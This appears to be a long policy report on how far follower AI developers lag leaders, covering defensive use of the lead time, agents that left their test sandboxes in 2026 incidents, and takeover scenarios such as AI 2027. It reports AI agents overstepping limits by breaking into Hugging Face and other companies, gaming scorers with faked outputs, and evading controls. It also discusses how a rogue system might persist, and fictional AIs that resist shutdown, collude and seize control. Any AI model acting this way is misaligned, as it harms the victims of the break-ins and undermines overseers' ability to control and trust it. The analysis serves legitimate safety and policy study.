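In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a few leading developers reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. Toner argues that the cost of any given capability falls too quickly for permanent containment to be a good plan, and that governments and companies should instead use the buffer to prepare.

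For Mythos Preview, defenders had a real buffer and used it. It was also long enough to deal with a single flaw. The industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes earlier. A partner that found a flaw on 7 April could therefore have fixed it and given users several weeks to update before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, 143 days after the announcement. The water companies and hospitals that joined on 2 June had only 87 days, less than the standard period for a single flaw. Even so, the number of flaws waiting for the same few people was a bigger problem than the shortage of time for each one.

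Because the lag on hacking has shrunk, AISI warns that defenders have only a short window before today's leading abilities may be available without the same safeguards. The open-source figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If maintainers fix 100 flaws a month, cutting the lag by three months means 300 fewer repairs before followers catch up. A longer lag would also help less than this suggests, because at the recent pace each extra month adds about 550 reported flaws to the unfixed backlog, which only faster repair would shrink.

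A follower's model may not find the flaws that are still open. Mythos Preview found some that had survived decades of human review, which a weaker model may miss. But attackers don't need to find the hardest flaws. Lawfare argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for organising attacks, even though one of them, Kimi K2.5, was worse than the leading models at discovering and exploiting flaws.

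A fix also protects users only after they install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a corrected version, and says this doesn't guarantee that many users have it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack spread around the world in May 2017, but the attack still disabled hospital computers in Britain. A published fix can even put people who are slow to update in more danger, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison quicker and cheaper. So a count of fixes can't show how much safer users became during the buffer, and there seems to be no good public count of installations.

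*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected once an ability has spread to a given extent, through measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. By this definition, restricted access and Z.ai's two-week delay were not themselves adaptation, but they gave time for it, because they mainly postponed the ability's spread. Project Glasswing put most of its effort into defence, specifically repairing code.

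Some of the cheapest defences, such as strict access controls, secure settings and detailed logs, help even against flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic and AISI both recommend all three. These measures also remain useful when the next model arrives, unlike a repair to one program. Tested backups let a hospital restore its records after an attack. Anthropic's figures don't show how many organisations took such steps during the head start, and its progress reports are mostly about finding and fixing flaws.

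Followers' models are useful to defenders too. A volunteer who isn't in an early-access programme can run GLM-5.3 on their own code. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks low prices give defenders a strong reason to choose open models. These models help find flaws, and although there are already too many reports of flaws, the same models may also be able to write fixes. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes.

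### Why the same head start would be worth less in biology

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) warns that people can remove the guardrails of open-weight models, and it mentions both biological and cyber abilities. The leaders restrict both kinds of request in much the same way, but defenders can use a head start differently in each field.

A software defender can search the actual program an attacker would target, test a repair in minutes and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A biological defender can't make a vaccine in advance against every pathogen somebody might design, so work on a specific vaccine starts when the pathogen is known, which may be after its release.

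COVID-19 shows how long it can take to get from designing a vaccine to vaccinating people. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost eleven months after the genome appeared, and most of the world's people had to wait until 2021 or later for a dose. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to a first authorisation to 100 days. Even if it succeeded and work could begin on the first day, a buffer of 143 days would leave about six weeks to make the doses and vaccinate everyone.

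A head start in biology would therefore have to go into measures that work against many pathogens, such as stocks of protective masks, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These take years to build, so starting only when a leader's model can help someone make a weapon would be much too late. A lag of five to seven months, which was useful to software companies, would be short for almost all of this work.

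Some computers, though, are almost as slow to protect as people. The controllers in a power station or a medical scanner may run for decades, and their owners often can't update them without stopping the machine or having it certified again. For these machines, too, most of the delay comes after somebody has written the fix, and a more capable leader can do little to shorten it.

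## Incidents: which developers' systems have escaped control

Restricted access and faster repairs mainly protect computers from people who would misuse a follower's model, but a rogue system could do damage without any such person. A follower could plausibly build the first one, because a developer struggling to catch up has less time and money for precautions. However, the publicly known incidents so far come from developers that had models at or near the frontier. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that run programs and take other actions by themselves, broke into outside organisations' systems several times. The developers that have admitted this are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

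### The break-ins of 2026

The largest incident arose from a test OpenAI ran in July to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions through an internal service that supplied them with software, using it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. The first message dates from 12 May, when some of the models were still in training.

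On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff rebuilt it, which deleted the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed the problem on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity in its own network. By then, agents had gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents the next day.

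Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The investigators took no payment, but their narrow brief excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its later repairs.

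The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents soon had the right answers by cheating, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they got them. Many joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

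One OpenAI team saw the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July crash did not know what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI's agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language, in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

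Most of the other known cases share one cause. The Israeli company Irregular runs hacking tests for all four developers, and a mistake in its setup left some test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta and Irregular giving the same explanation for Meta's case. OpenAI had one of these accidents too. Its model exploited a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026).

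| Developer and model | Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | How it stopped or came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mainly an unreleased model | July, after unauthorised activity from May | Dozens of Hugging Face servers; OpenAI's own research network | A security alert led staff to stop the test runs |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | One organisation's database, in four runs | The model carried on after recognising that the system was real; Anthropic found the runs in a later review |
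| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Between April and July | 15 real systems that installed malicious software the model had published | The site hosting the software removed it automatically after about an hour |
| Anthropic, unreleased research model | Between April and July | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Disclosed 5 August | One company's systems | Irregular told Meta |
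| Google, a Gemini model | May | Three companies' accounts | The model stopped each time, according to Google |

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions.

None of these systems was fully rogue. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models were doing the task they had been given, but in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents came much closer to going rogue, because they tampered with the company's own network and some wrote in their reasoning that they had no permission. But they ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could still switch them off.

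### Why the list says little about followers

A list of known incidents can mislead about where they happen, because

known incidents = test runs × chance of a break-in per run × chance that someone notices × chance that the public hears.

In an invented example, a leader makes 100,000 runs, and one in 20,000 ends in a break-in. The leader notices 80% of these five break-ins and 75% of those become public, so the public hears of three. A follower is four times as likely to have a break-in on each run but makes only 10,000 runs, so it has two. It notices 30% of them and discloses 30% of those, so the public can expect to hear of 0.18. With figures like these, one would expect the public record to contain only leaders even if followers were considerably more careless.

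Leaders probably run more of the dangerous tests, and their agents can do more when something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, which a weaker model might not have managed. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach this level soon. The break-ins in Irregular's tests needed much less skill. Anthropic's models used weak passwords and other basic techniques, and one of Google's guessed a password. Models from several followers could have done the same if someone had left the connection open.

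Incidents are also easy to miss. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. At that rate, a developer that reviewed 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of finding even one. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered, two had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

Even a developer that knows about a break-in may not disclose it. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. The public learned of them in September, from the *Wall Street Journal*. Google said it saw no need to announce them because its model had stopped and had harmed nobody. If a company as closely watched as Google thought this reasonable, a smaller company in a country where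 the press investigates less might well think so too.

Followers have reported some misbehaviour by their systems, mostly in technical papers. *Let It Flow* (2025), from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an agent in training that opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither helped with its task. The team found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. The paper came out in December 2025, but the press didn't notice until March 2026, when Axios covered it in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's agents searched its training computers for leftover answers, and that one tried to get round the controls the company then added.

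These two papers describe the same kind of behaviour as OpenAI's report, on a smaller scale. Agents trained by trial and error learn to cheat, and some of the cheating extends outside the sandbox. The behaviour seems to come from the training method, which leaders and followers share, so any difference between them would have to be in how well they contain it.

METR wants independent investigators to look into such incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They can already run the models of lagging developers that release their weights, but a government or a court would probably have to compel the other kinds of access.

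### What followers do to keep control

The broadest comparison of companies' precautions is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from A (best practice) to F (fail). The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas that make it up.

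| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the highest grades also led Epoch's index in May. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework, which sets out the abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The reviewers thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation. The failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, so weak precautions are not limited to China.

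The grades depend as much on how open a company is as on how careful it is. The experts worked from public documents and a questionnaire that four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return. A company that monitors its agents closely but publishes nothing would score badly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has little to do with how well it secures a sandbox. The Institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack or Z.ai's decision in August to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests.

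The incidents also involved the two highest-scoring developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents were already reaching systems they should not have reached while the experts were grading. The Institute finds the leaders' frameworks weak and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own when nearing a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is one way followers affect how careful the leaders are.

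Government tests of followers' models have mostly measured how easily people can misuse them, rather than whether the models escape control. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports the results of using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its own rules. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government had a political interest in the result. However, independent researchers found much the same in a later model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts, and a jailbreak written for its predecessor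 still worked unchanged.

The CAISI evaluation also tested hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulation, some sent fraudulent emails or handed over passwords. A hijacked agent escapes its user's control, but the outsider is still directing it.

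A model that complies with every request is not necessarily more likely to act without being asked. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face. But open-weight models can have both problems, because much of what keeps an agent in bounds is outside the model. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and controlling software from the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its monitoring system, which was off during these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

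Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide whether to use such protections. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's view that monitoring and limits on users can't reliably carry over to models that anyone can run. A careful developer can therefore train and test a model without incident, publish the weights, and have no influence over a stranger who runs it for a month with a broad goal and access to a bank account.

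### Whether careless developers will be too weak to matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that companies can neglect safety and still compete. They are rejecting one reason not to worry about followers, which is that the skills needed to build a powerful AI and the discipline needed to control it may go together, so that companies that neglect safety would tend to fall behind. They point to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and to Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both remained giants of very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares blame competition, because cutting corners got products to market sooner and more cheaply. Their example from AI is xAI, which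 won a contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025 while its chatbot was in the news for calling itself Adolf Hitler.

These examples can't show how often reckless companies succeed, because they include only companies that were already successful. But a few are enough to disprove the claim that recklessness and competence never go together. The benchmark results are better evidence. DeepSeek has a failing safety grade and Z.ai barely passes, yet most estimates put their models less than a year behind the leaders. Some harms need only a fixed level of capability, which a careless developer can reach by continuing to improve its models, even if it never leads.

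However, even a company with no interest in safety has commercial reasons to stop its agents from misbehaving, and it can copy the methods that others publish. An agent that cheats in training costs its developer money at once, whereas Volkswagen's cheating cost the company nothing until regulators caught it. Alibaba's agent took chips away from the training run, and OpenAI's agents brought down an internal service. The company has less reason to look for misbehaviour that doesn't affect its results, which is the kind that would allow an agent to persist unnoticed.

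Yudkowsky and Soares don't see followers as the main danger, because they think no team using anything like present methods could build superintelligence without a catastrophe. They call the more cautious companies reckless too. If they are right, the main danger is whichever developer builds superintelligence first, whatever its safety grade, and that would most likely be the leader. Followers are the likelier source of a catastrophe only if careful development works and the leader is careful.

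### What a weaker rogue system would need

The more serious reply to worries about lagging developers is that a rogue system built by one of them would not be the strongest AI in the world. Leaders, governments and security companies would have better systems, and more of them, to find it and shut it down. This applies Christiano's argument about shares of influence to a rogue system that starts with almost nothing. Whether the reply works depends on how the system would get computing power and money and how well it could hide.

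An agent that runs only on its developer's computers lasts until the developer turns it off. To survive that, it needs a copy of its weights on machines the developer does not control. A closed developer's agent would have to steal the weights. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out, and OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model after the July attack. An agent built on an open-weight model could download its weights like anyone else. That access is the best reason to expect the first lasting rogue system to run on a follower's model, even if the follower's safety work is excellent.

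The system would then need chips. Renting the 64 in Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 would cost about $1.1 million a year, assuming an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour. Those chips could run many copies of the agent at once, but running a single copy would cost just as much. To be cheap and inconspicuous, the system would have to use a smaller, less capable model that fits on one chip.

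To rent computers, a rogue system could sell legitimate work such as programming. But customers could use better models themselves, often at low prices, so a system that lagged behind would be at a severe disadvantage. A lag would matter less for theft, which requires only one victim with poor security, and the break-ins of 2026 suggest there are many. Mining cryptocurrency is profitable mainly on chips that someone else is paying for, since otherwise people would routinely rent chips to do it. Alibaba's agent had access to such chips, but the company's firewall detected the activity.

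Small payments can also be an obstacle. Anthropic's Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious software, and it needed a phone number to get the account. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for the number, and all of them failed. It eventually got an account from an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from AISI, measures the skills a model needs to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It could rent computers from a cloud provider and steal weights that had only simple protection. Models did worse at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Each test covered a single step, but a real system would have to complete all of them in a row. Developers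 have since released much stronger models, so the results are better evidence of which steps are hard than of what a follower's model can do today.

OpenAI's agents give mixed evidence on concealment. They used forbidden channels for 68 days, from the first message to the alert of 19 July, inside one of the most sophisticated AI companies, but they weren't particularly trying to hide. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to aim at deceiving people. More than 7% of the transcripts did contain faked outputs, which the agents were using to practise hiding their cheating from the scorer, but all the fakes were easy to spot. The agents also got in each other's way and overloaded the service they depended on. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue* summarises a METR report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as finding that agents could secretly start small rogue operations at these companies, but that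 the operations did not survive a thorough investigation.

Outside a company, nobody would have the complete logs that made OpenAI's investigation possible. A cloud provider sees a paying customer, or a stolen account whose owner may not check the bill for weeks. The defenders' stronger AI helps only if someone has set it to monitor the right machines, and in 2026 it usually wasn't monitoring them. An automatic filter removed Mythos 5's software within an hour, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of the intrusion from Anthropic.

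A weaker rogue system could therefore probably break in somewhere and might last for some time, but growing would be much harder. Ordinary computer worms can survive for years because they are tiny and can run on neglected office computers. A model like Kimi K3 is far larger and needs a rack of expensive chips, whose owner expects to earn money from them. Each additional rack would mean another bill and another chance for somebody to notice. By the time the system had a large share of the world's chips, defenders would know it was there.

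## Scenarios and plans: what their authors assume about a lead

A scenario combines things that forecasts and benchmarks measure separately. Anyone who writes about a company two months ahead of its rivals also has to decide who owns the chips, who steals from whom and how governments respond. The AI Futures Project, whose takeoff forecast allowed about thirteen months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, has published three scenarios that treat followers differently. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), has two endings. The second is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The third, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise from an interview with Kokotajlo.

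| Scenario | Followers' lag | Speed of takeoff | What the follower does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | American rivals 3 to 9 months; China six months, then two after a theft, then three | Nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | China offers a pause, which the United States refuses. Its AI later makes a secret pact with the leader's AI | A joint successor to both AIs kills almost everyone in 2030 |
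| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same at first; China draws level by December 2027 | Thirteen months | China's AI betrays its government in return for a share of space | The American side gets most of space, China's AI the rest |
| Competing AIs | Two American rivals one month; China more than six months | As in *AI 2027*, until a treaty stops AI development at the end of 2027 | A rival with a safer AI takes over the leader's chips. China's AI allies itself with the leader's escaped AI | Three AIs divide space, and humans keep a quarter |
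| *AI 2040* | Leaders let followers catch up | About a decade of controlled progress, with superintelligence in 2040 | Joins a verified agreement and can see the leaders' research | Several companies in several countries reach the same level |

### Two endings for a Chinese follower

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about six months ahead of DeepCent, China's best AI company, in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model in February 2027, and by August the lead is down to two months. But OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research on algorithms tenfold in June and 25-fold in August, so those two months contain roughly two to four years of progress on algorithms at the old pace. DeepCent's own AI gives it only a tenfold speed-up, it has half as many chips as OpenBrain, and the Americans have caught the last Chinese spy.

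The other American companies drop out earlier. In July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, and they ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. The request fails because the President already supports OpenBrain.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs in September that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and in the race ending it votes six to four to do so. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

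Agent-4's successor soon far surpasses every human, while the Chinese AI of early 2028 is only mildly superhuman. Both are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. Each helps persuade its own government to enter an arms race. The two then propose a peace in which both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together and which secretly serves them. After killing almost everyone, Consensus-1 reshapes the Earth to suit the goals of both Agent-4 and the Chinese AI.

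In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December 2027 the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. OpenBrain recovers its lead because the President makes the five leading American followers sell it most of their computing power. This raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold.

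That July the Chinese AI, without its government's knowledge, offers the American AI a deal. The American AI, which shares its developers' aims in this ending, gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, the Chinese AI would also let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government. A bloodless coup topples that government in about 2030, after its own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress protests.

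### Why the weaker AI gets anything

In both endings of Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*, the weaker AI receives a share of space because it could still do a lot of damage. Each country has missiles, drones and factories, and a war would destroy much of what the stronger AI stands to win, so the stronger AI loses less by giving up a share. The size of the share depends on relative strength, and *AI 2027* describes the process as closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to a negotiation.

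Since neither AI trusts the other, the deal depends on hardware. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight all of its opponent's machines and the 30% of its own that now enforce the treaty.

The people behind the follower do much worse than their AI. DeepCent's staff and the Chinese government believe they have a peace treaty, but in one ending they lose power and in the other they die. By then DeepCent is no longer an independent actor, although its AI is. A follower's company, government and model can therefore differ in whether they still matter.

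None of the important followers in *AI 2027* is twelve months behind. On the race ending's timeline, a developer that far behind would build its own superhuman coder in March 2028, three months after the leader reached superintelligence. Russia is further behind than China but has a large nuclear arsenal. In the slowdown ending it only hints at "strategic countermeasures" and takes no part in the settlement, which fits badly with the argument that a nuclear deterrent keeps a weaker state relevant. The closest *AI 2027* comes to explaining this is a note on the race ending, where the authors imagine a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines.

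### Whether two AIs could keep such a bargain

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen accepts that a weaker AI would have some bargaining power, since it might get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres. Gatlen puts the chance that DeepCent's AI would have enough influence for a deal at about 70% if negotiating had no downside, but has doubts about carrying the deal out.

The weaker AI has to check that the stronger one isn't cheating in the design of their common successor, and it may not understand the tricks it is looking for. Merging two sets of values could also take too long, because a model's values are mixed up with everything else it has learned. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that extracting and transplanting values accurately would take more than a year. In the meantime, the humans might become suspicious or somebody else might build a better model.

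Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery to a fight. In an invented example, a fight destroys both AIs half the time, the American AI wins 40% of the time and the Chinese AI wins 10%. Both would do better with a draw that gives the American AI an 80% chance of control and the Chinese AI a 20% chance. Both would also prefer any other draw that gives the Chinese AI between a 10% and a 60% chance. But somebody has to run the draw and delete the loser, and no third party is stronger than the two AIs.

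*AI 2027* argues that if developers can make a superintelligence follow a written set of principles, they can also make it follow a treaty. That would solve the problem of building Consensus-1, the treaty-enforcing AI in the scenario, but the weaker side would still have to check what it had agreed to. A longer lag would therefore leave a follower with less to threaten the leader with and less able to judge whether the leader's offer is honest.

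Gatlen also thinks the authors are inconsistent about followers. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, has said they feature a single leading American company because a fast takeoff turns even a small lead into a big gap in capability. Gatlen asks why DeepCent is then a close competitor while Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not. DeepCent does have stolen weights and state backing, but in early 2027 the other American companies together have five times as many chips. Gatlen expects them to stay close by hiring the leader's staff and learning from its models, and to use their political influence against any attempt to merge them into one project.

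### Rivals one month behind

In the second scenario, OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only one month behind at the start of 2027. The AI Futures Project kept the calendar of *AI 2027* but made two main changes. It added close rivals and changed how Agent-4 responds to the threat of a shutdown.

Close competition pushes the companies to sell powerful AI earlier. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The deaths turn the public and the government against careless development sooner than in *AI 2027*. Elaris falls further behind because it insists on models whose reasoning its staff can follow, and it ends up with the most trustworthy AI of the three companies.

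When OpenBrain's Agent-4 comes under suspicion, the government has Elaris's AI and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph. The United States can give up its best model because a lagging developer has one nearly as good. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain has to build the replacement itself.

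However, Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and it has formed an alliance with China's leading AI. After the shutdown it spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries without a frontier developer, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, start using it and can now threaten the leader with AI it once owned. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

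The two misaligned AIs put their own chance of taking over the world at 10% and expect to lose an all-out war, but they still obtain three-quarters of the resources in space, half for the Chinese AI and a quarter for Agent-4. Elaris's AI accepts the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies because it wants to prevent deaths in a war and, like the people it serves, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. A leader that cared less about casualties would have conceded much less. The misaligned AIs have to bargain in December 2027 because America's larger stock of chips will soon put Elaris's AI far ahead of them. A follower in this position has the most influence just before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

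A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* objected that the story doesn't explain how control of resources passes from companies to the AIs. Companies get chips through investors and public support. An AI that wants a quarter of space needs some other way to make everyone respect its claim, which in the story is Consensus-1.

### How much the stories can tell us

A scenario can test whether a set of assumptions is consistent. Kokotajlo, for instance, admits in a comment on the second scenario that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. An AI capable enough to outwit its developers would probably resist, so the ending's assumptions conflict. The second scenario corrects this. It also works a little like an experiment, since its author changed two main assumptions, kept most of the others, and found that a close follower could replace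 the leader.

A scenario can't tell us how likely its events are. A long chain of events is improbable even when each event is likely, and ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance all happen only about 11% of the time. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it still calls itself one of many possible futures. It also says that AI's rise past human ability could be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. At the slow end, the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence would become almost four years, and a developer twelve months behind would build its own superhuman coder about a quarter of the way through that period.

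Agreement between scenarios from one group is also weak evidence. The second scenario's author tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and arrived at Consensus-1 again. The similarity surprised him, and because he had taken the idea from *AI 2027*, he couldn't tell whether it reflected something real or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo thinks the events are a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things often happen in the group's exercises.

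### A plan in which followers catch up

*AI 2040* describes the future Kokotajlo's group wants, in which the United States and China agree to avoid an intelligence explosion. The agreement later covers every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

- Developers slow down, so that research makes progress every year without exploding.
- They publish how they train their models and what happens inside their research clusters.
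- AI spreads widely, and other companies and countries catch up with the frontier.
- Governments can undo the build-up. If the agreement fails, they destroy the data centres built under it.

Under this plan, lagging developers need little extra effort to catch up if the leader stops accelerating and publishes its methods, much as followers in growth models catch up once the leader reaches a ceiling. Development then pauses in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts, a level that several companies in several countries reach. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the changes would take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than a single year.

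A leader might accept this because its own lead endangers it. Kokotajlo compares the agreement to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which the leading powers restrained themselves to get a deal. He thinks leaders have a stronger motive for restraint with AI. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to attack it, but he considers it more likely than not that AI would turn on its developers under current conditions. A president also can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be very useful for that.

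The fourth principle is there because chips accumulate during a slowdown. Kokotajlo worries that if the agreement broke down, developers would race again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. At the recent growth rate of 4.2 times a year that Davidson and colleagues report, a tenfold increase takes about nineteen months and a hundredfold increase just over three years. A failed agreement could therefore be worse than none, because the new race would give followers and governments less time to react.

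The agreement depends on detecting cheating. The authors estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and that the monitoring hardware would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. They conclude that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. Whether that is right depends on how much research slows down when a project has fewer chips. In one *AI 2027* scenario, a hidden cluster with 5% of the chips does research about 5% as fast, so by the same rule a project with 1% would move at about 1% of full speed. Forethought's growth equation gives less weight to chips, and by that equation the same project would move at about 6% of full speed. If the agreement stretches one year of progress into ten, the open projects move at about 10%. The secret project would still be slower,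 but not by much, and it could read everything the others published.

The authors put the chance that something like their plan happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He believes much of China's progress comes from copying American progress, so slowing the leader would also slow the follower. If he is right, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than the length of the slowdown suggests, though the size of this effect is unknown.

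### Plans that treat a lead as a budget

Most plans expect less cooperation. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. His Plan A resembles the plan of the same name in *AI 2040*.

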